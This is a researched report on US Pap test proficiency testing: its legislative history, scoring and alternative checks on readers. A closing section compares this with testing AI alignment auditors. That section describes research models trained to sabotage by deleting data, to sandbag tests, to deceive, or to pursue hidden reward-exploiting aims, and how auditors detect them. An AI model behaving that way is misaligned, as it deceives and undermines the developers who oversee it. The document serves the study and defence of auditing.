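The 103 members of the House of Representatives who objected to individual testing in September 2005 also asked the health department to suspend the test until it had revised the regulations. They wrote that the rules ignored newer technology and that the federal government, by penalizing individuals, took over the states' role in licensing. CMS replied that none of this justified interrupting a test that the statute required.

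The House then passed the Proficiency Testing Improvement Act on 17 December 2005, one day after a member introduced it. The bill would have suspended the test for a year. Before resuming it, the department would have had to update the scoring, take account of how laboratory staff make decisions together, and limit testing to once every two years at most. The Senate health committee decided to hold the bill until the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee (CLIAC) had given its advice, according to a CMS official who briefed CLIAC in June 2006. CLIAC gave its advice that month, but the Senate never acted on the bill.

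Later bills would have gone further and abolished the test. They would instead have required each laboratory to ensure that its readers took part every year in an approved education programme with practice slides, and to record the results. The House passed this version, the Cytology Proficiency Improvement Act, in April 2008. In the Senate it had 43 cosponsors, according to CAP Today, but the session ended in December without any action.

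These bills also weaken the claim that CMS had invented individual testing. If existing law had already allowed an education programme in place of a test, Congress would not have needed a new law to create one.

### The 2009 proposal

CLIAC had meanwhile set up a working group of practising pathologists and cytotechnologists, which met for two days in March 2006. The committee made its recommendations in June, and CMS published its proposal in January 2009. The table compares the recommendations and the proposal with the existing rules and the consortium's demands.

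| | Rules since 1992 | Consortium, 2006 | CLIAC, 2006 | CMS proposal, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 1 year | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| Slides in the first test | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Who must pass | Each reader | The laboratory | Each reader | Each reader |
| Scoring grids | Separate | Separate | The same for everyone | Separate |
| Score with one high-grade slide called negative and no other mistake | 85, fail | 90, pass | 90, pass | 90, pass |
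| Field validation | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
| Test material | Glass slides | Must suit newer technology | Glass, digital or other approved media | Glass, digital or other approved media |

CMS accepted most of CLIAC's advice but chose a shorter interval. It also kept separate grids, so pathologists would still have lost points for confusing low-grade and high-grade lesions.

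The change that attracted the most attention was the end of automatic failure for missing one high-grade slide. On the proposed test, a correct answer earned 5 points and missing a high-grade slide lost 5 points, so nineteen correct answers and one such miss gave 95 − 5 = 90, which is a pass. XIFIN's *Cytology Proficiency Testing* (2009), in a medical billing newsletter, incorrectly stated that test takers could miss up to two high-grade slides and still pass. Two misses would give 90 − 10 = 80, and CMS's *Proposals to Improve Cytology Proficiency Testing* (2009) states that missing two would mean automatic failure.

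Under the proposal, a reader who missed one high-grade slide would have needed full marks on all of the other 19 to pass. A reader with a 95% chance of full marks on each slide would manage that only 38% of the time (0.95¹⁹), and one with a 97.5% chance would manage it 62% of the time. The proposal would have spared some good readers who made one bad mistake, but far from all.

The proposal would have made the test harder for cytotechnologists who habitually called doubtful slides abnormal. Without the partial credit, a cytotechnologist could have passed a 20-slide test with at most two false alarms, compared with four under the existing grid.

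The proposal would also have required proctors to complete training and take an exam on the test procedure. If a laboratory ran the test improperly, everyone tested there would have scored zero. Programmes would have had to explain their appeals process in writing, because some people who failed in 2005 hadn't known they could appeal.

CMS would have made field validation compulsory without specifying how many readers must try a slide or how many must agree. The testing programmes had asked for this freedom, arguing that the best criteria might change. CMS would have judged each programme's criteria at approval and reapproval, and programmes would have had to disclose their procedures to participants. This was a reasonable compromise, though it would have let the programmes keep different standards. Much of this would only have confirmed existing practice. CAP already validated its slides,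 and ASCP had told CLIAC in 2006 that at least 40 people had read every slide in its programme, with 90% agreement.

### Why CMS withdrew it

CAP opposed the proposal. On 6 March 2009 it sent its members an alert, reposted by Kaplan (2009), asking them to write to CMS that day and providing a sample letter. CAP argued in the alert that the proposal made changes only "at the margins" and left a "flawed and punitive" model in place. Ten days later, CAP's president asked CMS to withdraw the proposal so that the agency could consider alternatives. CAP favoured the education programme in the bill the House had passed.

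The SBA Office of Advocacy (2009), which represents small businesses within the federal government, asked CMS to analyze the costs more fully. CMS expected the change to leave the burden about the same, while laboratories expected it to add administrative costs. The office also passed on the industry's view that a test nearly everyone passes must be too easy to be useful, although pass rates alone can't show this.

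By the deadline, CMS had received 690 submissions containing 6,503 comments. According to CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Testing*, most comments asked CMS to replace the test with continuing education. CAP's campaign probably explains some of this agreement, so the count is a poor measure of how many Pap test readers would have preferred the old rules to the new ones.

CMS withdrew the proposal in April 2011. It explained that the comments conflicted with the law because education programmes "do not meet the statutory requirements for the number and frequency of slides". This is wrong as worded. The statute sets no number of slides and requires only that testing be "periodic". The number and the exact interval come from the regulation, which CMS was free to change. But CMS's conclusion still holds, because the statute requires proficiency testing of individuals, which education alone doesn't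 provide.

This explains why CMS couldn't give most commenters what they asked for, but not why it also dropped its own proposal. The statute would have allowed 20 slides, a two-year interval, compulsory field validation and a new scoring grid, so CMS could have issued a final rule with all of these despite the objections. It gave no separate reason for abandoning them. Perhaps it saw little point in imposing a reform that was meant to satisfy the profession but hadn't, especially as failure rates had fallen since 2005.

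The critics therefore got the update withdrawn, but no replacement followed. *In mandated cytology PT, fatal flaws remain* (Lane, 2011) reports CAP's concern that CMS had not kept the programme up to date with science and technology since 1992, though CAP itself had asked CMS to withdraw the update. CAP had some reason in 2009 to hope that Congress would abolish the test, because a Senate bill had 43 cosponsors a few months earlier. Congress didn't abolish it, so Pap test readers still faced the automatic failure and the yearly test that CAP had criticised.

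### What remained binding

CMS announced the withdrawal on 8 April 2011 in a letter to the state agencies that inspect laboratories. Accounts of the letter seem to conflict. Lane lists ten "minor changes" to the test, including compulsory field validation, written appeals procedures, and new wording, with "challenges" replacing "slides" and "individuals who score <90" replacing "fail". In its own summary, CMS told laboratories to keep meeting the existing regulation.

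The summary also resolves most of the conflict. It says that CMS would carry out most of the experts' recommendations through "revised interpretive guidance and administrative policy". Guidance can explain how an agency applies a regulation, but it can't change what the regulation requires. Lane's list is therefore best read as a set of policies CMS intended to follow within the old rules. Some items, such as keeping the four response categories, changed nothing. The list omits the proposals that would have changed the rules most: a 20-slide first test, a longer interval and an end to the automatic failure.

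The difference between policy and law matters most for field validation. CMS approves the testing programmes and could press them to validate their slides during approval. But the regulation still doesn't require validation, so a programme that skipped it could argue that it had met the legal standard.

The September 2025 edition of the inspectors' manual lacks some of the promised changes. In it, CMS still refers to "slides" and to people who "fail", and describes a yearly test on ten slides. The manual covers laboratories' duties, so it wouldn't necessarily mention what testing programmes must do to validate their material, but the changes of wording would have belonged there.

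The 1992 rules are still in force in 2026. Maryland's programme, the first to gain approval, was still on the approved list in 2011, but CMS's *Proficiency Testing Programs* lists only CAP and ASCP for 2026. CMS could lengthen the test, change the scoring or allow digital slides through a new regulation, but only Congress could allow laboratories to be tested instead of their individual readers.

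## What other ways are there of checking individual readers?

A laboratory can check its readers on the patients' slides they report every day. This shows how they perform in routine work, but usually nobody knows the right answers. A laboratory can also use test slides, as the US proficiency test does, but with a different schedule or different consequences for a bad result.

| Check | What it measures | Main cost | What it misses |
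|---|---|---|---|
| Rescreening 10% of negative slides | Lesions that a cytotechnologist overlooked | A full second reading of each sampled slide | Most of the overlooked lesions |
| Rapid prescreening of every slide | Share of abnormal slides that a reader finds | About a minute per slide | Lesions that both readers overlook |
| Review of old negative slides | Errors before a known high-grade lesion | Small, because few slides qualify | Errors in women whose lesions nobody has found yet |
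| Comparison with biopsy | False alarms and wrong grades | Small, where a biopsy exists | Lesions reported as negative |
| Reporting ratios | How readily a reader calls cells abnormal | Almost nothing | Whether any particular answer was right |
| Repeated tests | Answers on slides of known category | Slides and working time | Behaviour in ordinary work |
| Education with feedback | The same, without fear of failing | Slides and working time | Readers who do badly and don't improve |

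### Rescreening negative slides

CAP requires the laboratories it accredits to rescreen at least 10% of each cytotechnologist's negative slides before reporting them, according to PathologyOutlines, a reference website. This rescreening reveals very little about any one cytotechnologist.

Suppose a cytotechnologist screens 10,000 slides a year and 3% of them are abnormal, including the "atypical" ones. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (2009) gives similar figures for a hospital laboratory in Montreal, whose screeners found 85% to 88% of the abnormal slides. It also estimates that a rescreener catches about 30% of the abnormal slides that the first screener missed. The table applies these numbers to three readers. The last column shows what the laboratory would conclude if it multiplied the misses it found by ten.

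| Share of abnormal slides the reader finds | Overlooked in a year | In the 10% sample | Found by rescreening | Chance that rescreening finds none | Share the laboratory would calculate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 64% | 98% |
| 85% | 45 | 4.5 | 1.35 | 26% | 95% |
| 70% | 90 | 9 | 2.7 | 7% | 89% |

A reader who catches 85% of abnormal slides misses three times as many as one who catches 95%, but rescreening would show more misses for the weaker reader in only 59% of years. If high-grade lesions, which are rarer still, make up 0.8% of slides and the weaker reader misses 15% of them, rescreening will reveal about one such miss every three years.

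The last column also explains a discrepancy that the Montreal study describes. Most US laboratories calculate from their rescreening that they find well over 95% of abnormal slides, while large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%. The laboratories' figure is higher because they calculate it as if the rescreener made no mistakes.

The 30% comes from a trial of a computerised screening system on 25,124 slides. *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) reports that people who rescreened negative slides missed 73% of the abnormal ones, more than three times the miss rate of the first readers. Rescreening lowered the laboratory's overall miss rate by less than 1%. Rescreeners can be expected to do poorly because a trained person has already overlooked the remaining lesions. These lesions are also rare, found on fewer than one slide in 200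 in the example above, and people miss more of them when they are rare.

Rapid prescreening avoids the main error in the calculation. In Montreal, one reader spent 45 to 90 seconds on every slide before another screened it fully, and neither knew the other's answer. The laboratory could then calculate what share of the known abnormal slides the quick reading had caught, and use that share to estimate how many the full screening had missed. If the quick readers catch half of the known abnormal slides and find ten that the full screening missed, the full screening probably missed about 20. The true number may be higher, because slides that one reader overlooks tend to be hard for the other too.

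Rapid prescreening of 10,000 slides takes 125 to 250 hours. Rescreening a tenth of the negative ones, at five to ten minutes a slide, takes about 80 to 160 hours. The extra time seems worthwhile because prescreening covers every slide. If it caught half of the 85% reader's misses, the laboratory would learn of about 22 a year instead of one or two. Laboratories in Canada and Britain use rapid prescreening, but US laboratories don't use it routinely.

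Even this method gives uncertain results for individuals. The Montreal screeners found between 64% and 100% of abnormal slides, but one had read only 281 slides, of which about nine would have been abnormal. One more miss would lower that person's result by 11 percentage points.

Another way to improve rescreening is to choose slides that are more likely to be abnormal. *Prospective and Retrospective Review of Gynecologic Cytopathology* (Neal, Brainard and colleagues, 2013) reports on 541 laboratories that answered a CAP survey. Most rescreened more than the minimum 10%, but 72% included less than 20% of high-risk cases. The conference that discussed the survey recommended rescreening every readily identifiable negative slide from a woman who had tested positive for high-risk HPV. *Rescreening Practices of Negative Papanicolaou Tests With Positive Human Papillomavirus Test Result* (Goyal,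 Davey and Souers) reports on a separate CAP survey, in which 59.4% of laboratories did not use HPV results to select slides.

Choosing high-risk slides to recheck is better for patients, but it makes comparisons between readers less fair. The recheck will find more misses by a cytotechnologist who happens to receive more slides from high-risk women. A laboratory that wants to protect patients and compare readers fairly needs a high-risk sample for the first purpose and a random sample for the second.

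### Working backwards from a known lesion

When a woman is found to have a high-grade lesion, the laboratory can re-examine her earlier negative slides for signs of it that a reader missed. Neal and colleagues report that 96.2% of laboratories went back only five years, and that 71.4% did the review only after a Pap result that was high-grade or worse. Neal and colleagues recommended also doing one after a high-grade biopsy, which would include women whose latest Pap test had missed the lesion too.

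*Retrospective Rescreening of Negative Cervical Cytology Samples Preceding Histologically Proven CIN2-3* (2015) describes such a review of 269 negative slides, all from women with a biopsy-proven high-grade lesion or cancer. Blind rescreening initially classed 21 as false negatives. The detailed results imply that nine of these were actually negative, seven were errors of interpretation and five were errors of screening, in which the reader had not noticed the abnormal cells. In seven of the 12 real errors, the abnormal cells were very sparse.

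The review therefore separated locating errors from interpretation errors, which a test score doesn't do, and it used the kind of slide that rarely gets into the test. But twelve errors in up to five years' slides, divided among all the readers in a laboratory, are too few to rank individual readers. The errors also come to light late, and only if the woman returns and someone finds the lesion.

A quicker check is to compare a reader's abnormal Pap results with the biopsies that follow, usually by calculating the share that the biopsies confirm. Davey and colleagues recommend having at least 20 pairs of results before calculating this share, but 20 pairs still give an imprecise estimate. If biopsies confirm 16 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%.

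This method reveals false alarms much better than misses, because most women with a negative Pap test never have a biopsy. A pathologist could get an excellent score by calling only the most obvious lesions abnormal. The method therefore suits cytotechnologists less well than pathologists, who mostly decide about slides that someone else has flagged.

### Reporting ratios

A laboratory can also count how often each reader gives each answer. The best-known measure is the number of "atypical" results divided by the number of definite lesions. A low ratio may mean that the reader dismisses doubtful cells as normal, while a high ratio may mean that the reader calls too many normal cells atypical.

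*The Role of Monitoring Interpretive Rates, Concordance Between Cytotechnologist and Pathologist Interpretations* (Clary, Davey and colleagues, 2013) found that 61% of 528 laboratories calculated this ratio for individual cytotechnologists and 38% for individual pathologists. It cites a study in which cytotechnologists with a ratio below 1.5 found significantly fewer abnormal slides than those with a ratio above 3. But a laboratory with a normal-looking ratio can still miss many lesions. The average laboratory had a ratio of about 1.5, and in a clinical trial several laboratories at or below that level found less than half of the more serious lesions.

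The Montreal study tested whether such figures could replace direct measurement. In its first eight months, when the laboratory found 85% of abnormal slides, the share of slides a screener called abnormal correlated at 0.83 with the share of abnormal slides that screener found. For the atypical ratio, the correlation was 0.67. In the next eight months, when the laboratory found 88%, the two correlations were 0.28 and 0.64. Both disappeared in a group of screeners chosen so that the group found 95%. This is partly because choosing only good screeners leaves little difference in skill for any measure to detect.

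Ratios are therefore most useful for noticing a reader who differs greatly from colleagues, and they are almost useless for people who read few slides. Someone who reads 500 slides a year sees about 15 abnormal ones. With ten atypical results and five lesions, the ratio is 2.0, but moving two slides from one group to the other changes it to 4.0 or 1.1. A reader who knows about the ratio can also raise it by calling more normal slides atypical, without finding any more lesions.

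### What US laboratories do now

The most recent data come from a CAP survey of laboratories in its 2022 education programme. Goyal (2025), in *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology*, analysed answers from 511 laboratories, though not all answered every question.

To assess cytotechnologists, 88.5% of the laboratories recorded how often the pathologist disagreed with them. This takes little extra work, because the pathologist has to examine the slide anyway. But it mainly covers slides the cytotechnologist has passed on, so it reveals false alarms and wrong grades more readily than missed lesions. It also treats the pathologist's answer as correct. Clary and colleagues suggested that laboratories have a formal procedure for settling these disagreements.

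To assess pathologists, 62.5% of laboratories examined cases in which the Pap result and the biopsy differed significantly. This method, too, shows little about lesions that the pathologist called negative. When choosing which negative slides to rescreen, 78.5% of laboratories counted a woman as high-risk if she had an untreated abnormal Pap result in the previous year, and 67.3% did so if she had a recent abnormal biopsy.

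### Britain judges readers over several rounds

Everyone who reads Pap tests for Britain's National Health Service (NHS) must take part in a scheme with two rounds a year, each with ten scored slides. The scheme became part of the NHS Cervical Screening Programme in 2004. The programme's *Gynaecological cytopathology EQA scheme* (2024) sets out the rules, and its *Changes to this edition of the gynaecological cytopathology EQA scheme* (2025) left the scoring and the consequences unchanged.

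A round counts as substandard for a reader in either of two cases:

- The reader's score falls below the 2.5th percentile, which puts it among the lowest in the reader's professional group.
- The reader calls a slide negative or inadequate when at least 80% of the group called it a low-grade lesion or worse.

The second rule is broader than the US rule for automatic failure. It also covers low-grade lesions, and it still applies if a reader calls a high-grade slide unsatisfactory.

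But one bad round leads only to a confidential letter and an offer of support. A reader with substandard results in two of three consecutive rounds has to produce a remedial plan, normally within four weeks. The suggested contents include workload figures and data on the reader's ordinary work, such as the share of abnormal slides a screener found or the share of a pathologist's positive results that biopsies confirmed. Another substandard result in either of the next two rounds takes the case to the chair of a national advisory panel. For pathologists, the chair sets up an investigation, and the employer and professional bodies may be told if the pathologist doesn't cooperate or has no reasonable explanation.

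Waiting for a second bad result protects good readers but catches weak ones slowly. The table covers six rounds, or three years, and assumes that results in different rounds are independent.

| Chance of a substandard result in each round | At least one in six rounds | Two out of three in a row at some point |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 20% | 1% |
| 20% | 74% | 25% |
| 50% | 98% | 80% |

The 3.6% failure rate in the first row comes from *Evaluation of Proficiency Testing as a Method of Assessing Competence*, a report by Gifford and colleagues on 247 readers from 17 laboratories in an earlier regional scheme. They concluded that repeated tests can detect readers who are consistently below standard, but seven readers fell short on the seventh test after six satisfactory ones.

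Only 63 people took part in all seven rounds. If the seven slips all came in the last round, at least 11% of the readers with a clean record failed it, three times the usual rate. That round may have contained an unusually hard slide. Under a rule based on a single result, all seven would have counted as failures, while the present British rule would have required results from the next rounds first.

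The scheme also takes its reference answers from the participants. A slide counts only if at least 80% of the group agree on whether it is negative, inadequate or abnormal, and at least six of the ten slides must reach that level. This removes ambiguous slides after they have been read, so nobody loses marks for them. But according to the protocol, the consensus "may or may not be correct". High-grade slides need a biopsy to enter the scheme, but the scoring follows the consensus even if it conflicts with the biopsy, so if 85% of readers overlooked a lesion, those who found it would lose marks.

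Ranking has a similar weakness. A few readers usually fall below the 2.5th percentile no matter how good the group is, and if everyone got worse together, the ranking wouldn't show it.

The British rules make pathologists' results more independent of the screeners' than the American rules do. British pathologists see the screeners' marks and know which slides the screeners referred, but they don't see the category the screeners suggested, and they have to examine the whole slide.

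### Australia and New York

Australia's scheme scores laboratories. The Australian Department of Health describes an older version with four surveys a year and five slides in each. An answer that differed from the expert panel's was acceptable if it wouldn't have harmed the patient, and a "major error" was one that might have had a significant effect on her treatment. One major error could send a laboratory to a review committee, and so could figures from its everyday reporting that fell outside national standards. An earlier attempt to turn survey results into a single indicator, which left out the figures from everyday work, had failed to identify poor laboratories reliably.

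From 2018 to 2021, the newer Australian programme gave laboratories feedback on their choice of summary line, the part of the report that gives the patient's risk category, without scoring it. Scoring began in 2022. *Cervical Screening Test Reporting in Australia*, by Greaves, Pagliuso and Lau, reports that errors fell significantly between 2018 and 2024. This is weak evidence that readers became better at reading slides, because the programme also helped to get unclear guidelines rewritten during those years, and choosing the summary line depends on applying reporting rules as well as on recognising cells.

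The best-known evidence on how often to test comes from New York, which ordered testing in 1964. Howerton told CLIAC that the state's failure rate did not change significantly when it moved from yearly tests to tests every two years in 1978. This suggests that readers' skills don't fade noticeably in the second year. The longer interval could still have done harm, because the failure rate doesn't count the errors that weak readers made between tests.

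### Education without a pass mark

CAP wanted to replace the US test with graded education, as in the bill that died in the Senate in 2008. Readers would examine practice slides every year and learn which of their answers were wrong, but a low score would not stop them from working. According to CMS, the slides had to be "designed to improve locator, recognition, and interpretive skills", and the bill also had rules on how each person's results would be used.

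Removing the pass mark has advantages. Readers have no reason to call a doubtful slide high-grade to be safe, and a programme can use difficult slides without putting anyone's career at risk. It can also explain readers' mistakes fully. When CLIAC discussed giving test-takers more feedback in 2006, one testing programme warned of a security problem, because it sometimes sent out a box again with the same slides. In an educational programme, it matters much less if readers discuss the answers.

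A disadvantage of educational programmes is that a weak reader can keep reading Pap tests. Education helps people who study their mistakes, but those who most need help may be the least likely to do so. CLIAC recommended encouraging laboratories to join educational programmes in addition to the test, which seems better than replacing the test with them.

CAP's Sodeman compared Pap test readers with radiologists, who don't have to pass a yearly test. Mammography is the closest case, because federal law regulates it separately. Under rules based on the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, a radiologist must read at least 960 examinations every two years and earn 15 education credits every three years. Each practice must also compare positive mammograms with biopsy results and analyse the outcomes for each radiologist.

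The comparison with mammography shows that the government can regulate screening without an individual test, but it doesn't support relying on education alone, because mammography combines education with a minimum amount of practice and an audit of real work. US laboratories already compare Pap results with biopsies, but the law sets a maximum number of slides for Pap test readers and no minimum. A minimum would affect the pathologists who screen only one day a year. An audit also works faster in mammography, because a missed breast cancer often becomes apparent within a year or two, while a missed cervical lesion may take ten years to become cancer.

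CMS objected that education alone doesn't satisfy the statute. That was a good reason not to adopt the plan by regulation, but it doesn't show that testing works better. Individual testing did expose weak groups of readers in Maryland. An educational programme that recorded scores could do that too, if someone were required to examine the scores and act on them.

### Which checks work well together

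The most dangerous error a cytotechnologist can make is to miss a lesion that nobody else will look for. Rapid prescreening measures how often this happens on ordinary slides, including difficult ones of the kind that field validation removes from the proficiency test. The test adds high-grade lesions with confirmed diagnoses, which are too rare in daily work to judge one person by. Combining the 10% rescreen with a count of disagreements with the pathologist is weaker than combining prescreening with the test, because neither the rescreen nor the count finds many overlooked lesions.

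Pathologists who work with a cytotechnologist need different checks. Biopsies show whether a pathologist raises too many false alarms, but not which lesions the pathologist wrongly dismissed. A test can check for that second kind of error, especially if it hides the cytotechnologist's answers, as the British scheme does.

The order of the checks matters too. In Britain, a poor run of test results leads to a review of the reader's ordinary work, which helps to separate bad luck from a real weakness. But someone who does well on clear test slides and badly at work will never trigger that review. Laboratories could catch such readers by also giving a longer test to anyone whose prescreening results or reporting ratios look unusual. The scarce test slides would then go mainly to the readers most in doubt. This would not help with readers who see only a few dozen patients' slides a year, because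 their workplace figures are mostly noise, so the choice for them is between a test and a required minimum number of slides.

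## What would a fair test of an AI alignment auditor's judgment need?

An alignment audit is an investigation of whether an AI model has goals or tendencies that its developer did not intend, such as flattering its users, hiding how capable it is, or damaging its developer's work. An alignment auditor plans the audit, judges the evidence and reports a conclusion. As with a Pap test, a mistaken all-clear can do harm for a long time, because the developer may release the model or use it to build the next one. There is no established way to check whether an auditor is good at this work.

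### Which parts of an audit rest on one person's judgment?

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a reduced version of the audit that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs before a release. An AI agent called Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 written instructions, scored them for worrying behaviour and wrote summaries. A human auditor then had to decide which of five models were trying to sabotage the company.

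The researchers had trained three of the five as saboteurs that did things like delete data and break code. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of them. The auditor caught the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations, which contained clear evidence that the averages had hidden. The auditor therefore had to judge which conversations to open, whether a destructive action was a blunder or part of a pattern, and how much confidence to express in the final report.

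An auditor has to choose what to open and decide what it means, much like a Pap test reader, who has to locate abnormal cells and interpret them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of AI agents that had the right evidence but misinterpreted it. The researchers had trained a model to become more excitable as a conversation went on. Agents with summaries describing exactly this still reported sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

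An auditor also needs a third skill, which is eliciting the evidence. A cytotechnologist receives a finished slide, but an auditor's evidence doesn't exist until someone draws it out of the model. An auditor who asks the wrong questions can miss a problem, just as a clinician taking a Pap sample can miss a lesion with the brush.

These studies weren't about Pap tests. The comparisons with cytology below are analogies, and the calculations based on the studies' figures are illustrations, not the studies' own findings.

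### Does anyone certify alignment auditors?

No government or professional body appears to certify or license individuals for auditing AI alignment. The nearest credential is Advanced in AI Audit, from ISACA, an association for IT auditors. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, the exam has 90 questions in three areas, and governance and risk makes up a third of it. ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified* requires candidates to hold an auditing certificate already and to complete 10 hours of AI education a year after they earn the credential. O*NET OnLine's *Certification* lists renewal every three years, without a second exam. The exam can test whether someone knows how to organise an audit, but not what they would conclude after a day with a deceptive model.

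The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares certifying people, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms. The government preferred to start by certifying people, but thought it might be premature to set up a regulated profession. It also found the quality of existing certificates hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

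A consortium chaired by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, began work in June 2026. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, so an exam is some way off. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems, but those bodies check how a company organises its AI work, not whether an auditor can recognise a faulty model.

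The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would license organisations to assess how the largest AI developers manage catastrophic risks. Each of these developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which would report at least every six months. An organisation applying for a licence would have to describe its staff's technical qualifications. A lead partner would sign each report and certify that the organisation was qualified. A wider group of developers would need a yearly outside audit, signed by a lead auditor, of whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

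Unlike CLIA, the bill's licensing provisions don't require individuals to take an exam, although the official in charge could perhaps add one by regulation. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved had reached the House floor. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed that the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

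### Models with a planted fault

The nearest thing to a reference slide is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The researchers know what they trained into it, and auditors who don't know try to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and challenged four human teams to discover that aim. Three succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

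*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder problem. One team trained five models, two of which were "sandbaggers" that did worse than they could on certain tests. The other three were harmless but had distracting quirks. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. They classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly.

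The auditor in the Anthropic experiment correctly classified all five models in the two hours allowed. But the researchers hadn't trained the sabotaging models to avoid detection, and the auditor already did this job in the company's real audits. Five correct answers are also weak evidence. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 tries, on average, and by the 95% standard used earlier for slides, a perfect score rules out only accuracies below 55%.

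AI agents can attempt the same case many times without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent solved the 2025 challenge in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many agents pooled their findings. A different agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 test models by training each of 14 behaviours into a model in four ways. Their agent named the right behaviour 36% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58% with the best additional tool.

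### Can the reference answer be wrong?

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know what they trained it to do, but the training may not have worked. They have to check that the model shows the behaviour, just as pathologists have to check that cells from a confirmed lesion reached the slide. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their models in 50 scenarios, and every model showed the planted behaviour more than the original model did.

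It is harder to establish that a model is harmless, because nobody can prove that it has no hidden fault. The two harmless models in the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues behaved worse than the versions of Claude that Anthropic releases, and the auditor caught one of them giving a clearly false report. A candidate could lose marks for finding a real problem that nobody had planted. Candidates should be able to appeal, as they can in CAP's test, and get credit if a panel finds their evidence sound.

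Nobody knows how closely planted faults resemble accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think the faults they planted may be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model. Taylor and colleagues warn that models deliberately built to sandbag may be harder to detect than models that sandbag by accident. The Pap test uses slides from real patients, although they are clearer than most difficult slides at work.

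### Do people agree about the same transcript?

A test could also take its reference answers from experts who label records of real conversations. How well this works depends on who the judges are and what they judge. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), people hired online answered yes-or-no questions about conversations between AI agents. On 53 transcripts with two judges each, the judges agreed 68% of the time (kappa 0.27).

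Specialists generally do better. Two researchers who labelled 100 responses for *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software work, agreed on 90% to 92% of them. In *DECOR* (2026), two experts on AI deception judged 600 scenarios. Kappa was 0.87 for the models' reasoning and 0.84 for their answers, compared with 0.46 for Pap slides.

Agreement is lower when the categories are hard to separate. The same two experts' kappa fell to 0.55 for answers about education, where strategic vagueness was hard to tell from a teacher's simplification. Five raters in *The Granularity Gap* (2026) agreed moderately on whether a reply was sycophantic (average pairwise kappa 0.58) but poorly on how sycophantic it was. Individual judges also differ. Three annotators in *Four Bridges* (2026) matched the study's automatic classification of deception in 75%, 83% and 96% of the same 24 runs.

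Some low kappas arise because faults are rare. *SpecEval* (2025) explains its low kappas this way, since most of the responses it studied complied with the rules. Suppose two judges each flag 5 responses in 100 and agree on 3 of them. They agree on 96 of the 100 responses, but kappa is only 0.58. If they still agreed on 96 but each flagged 50, kappa would be 0.92.

Even full agreement can't prove a label correct. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) makes this point about its own AI judges, because the responses they labelled have no independently known answer. Expert labels would be good enough for clear examples in a test of interpretation. For testing whether an auditor can find a hidden aim, a planted fault is better, because a convincing model might fool all the experts.

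### Trying out the cases, and paying for them

Trying out each case on many ordinary auditors, as CAP does with slides and readers, would be very hard because there are few auditors and each audit takes a long time. Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results.

AI agents could do much of this trial. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools and found that the cases varied widely in difficulty. With chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. A test that ignored such differences could give one candidate much easier cases than another. But agents fail in ways people don't, for example by losing track of a long investigation, so every case would still need a few human trials.

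The trials should keep the cases that strong auditors solve much more often than weak ones, rather than copy CAP's 90% rule.

The next table estimates the cost of a test from the time auditors had in the two experiments with human auditors, assuming a rate of $100 an hour. Treutlein and colleagues allowed two hours for five models, or 24 minutes each. Taylor and colleagues allowed 40 person-hours for five simple models in a practice game and 160 person-hours in the first part of the real game.

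| Time allowed per model | 10 cases | 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes (one auditor, with conversations already generated) | 4 hours, $400 | 16 hours, $1,600 |
| 8 person-hours (team, simple models) | 80 hours, $8,000 | 320 hours, $32,000 |
| 32 person-hours (team, difficult models) | 320 hours, $32,000 | 1,280 hours, $128,000 |

These figures leave out building the models, trying them out and running the AI agents. Even without that work, 40 difficult cases would take one person about 32 working weeks.

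Ten cases are too few, for the same reason that ten slides are. Suppose a strong auditor finds 70% of planted faults and a weak one finds 40%. With the Pap proficiency test's pass mark of 90, the strong auditor would fail a ten-case test 85% of the time, so the mark would have to be lower. With a mark of 60%, the strong auditor would pass 85% of the time and the weak one 17%. With the same mark and 40 cases, the strong auditor would pass 94% of the time and the weak one less than 1%.

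### Rare faults, and models that may notice the test

Between 40% and 100% of the models in these experiments had a planted fault. Serious hidden faults are presumably much rarer among the models that developers audit in practice, and research on Pap slides and mammograms suggests that people miss a larger share of abnormalities when they are rarer. A test with many faulty models would also make false alarms look less important than they are. If an auditor flags 90% of faulty models and 20% of harmless ones, a flag is correct 82% of the time when half the models are faulty, but only 8% of the time when one in 50 is.

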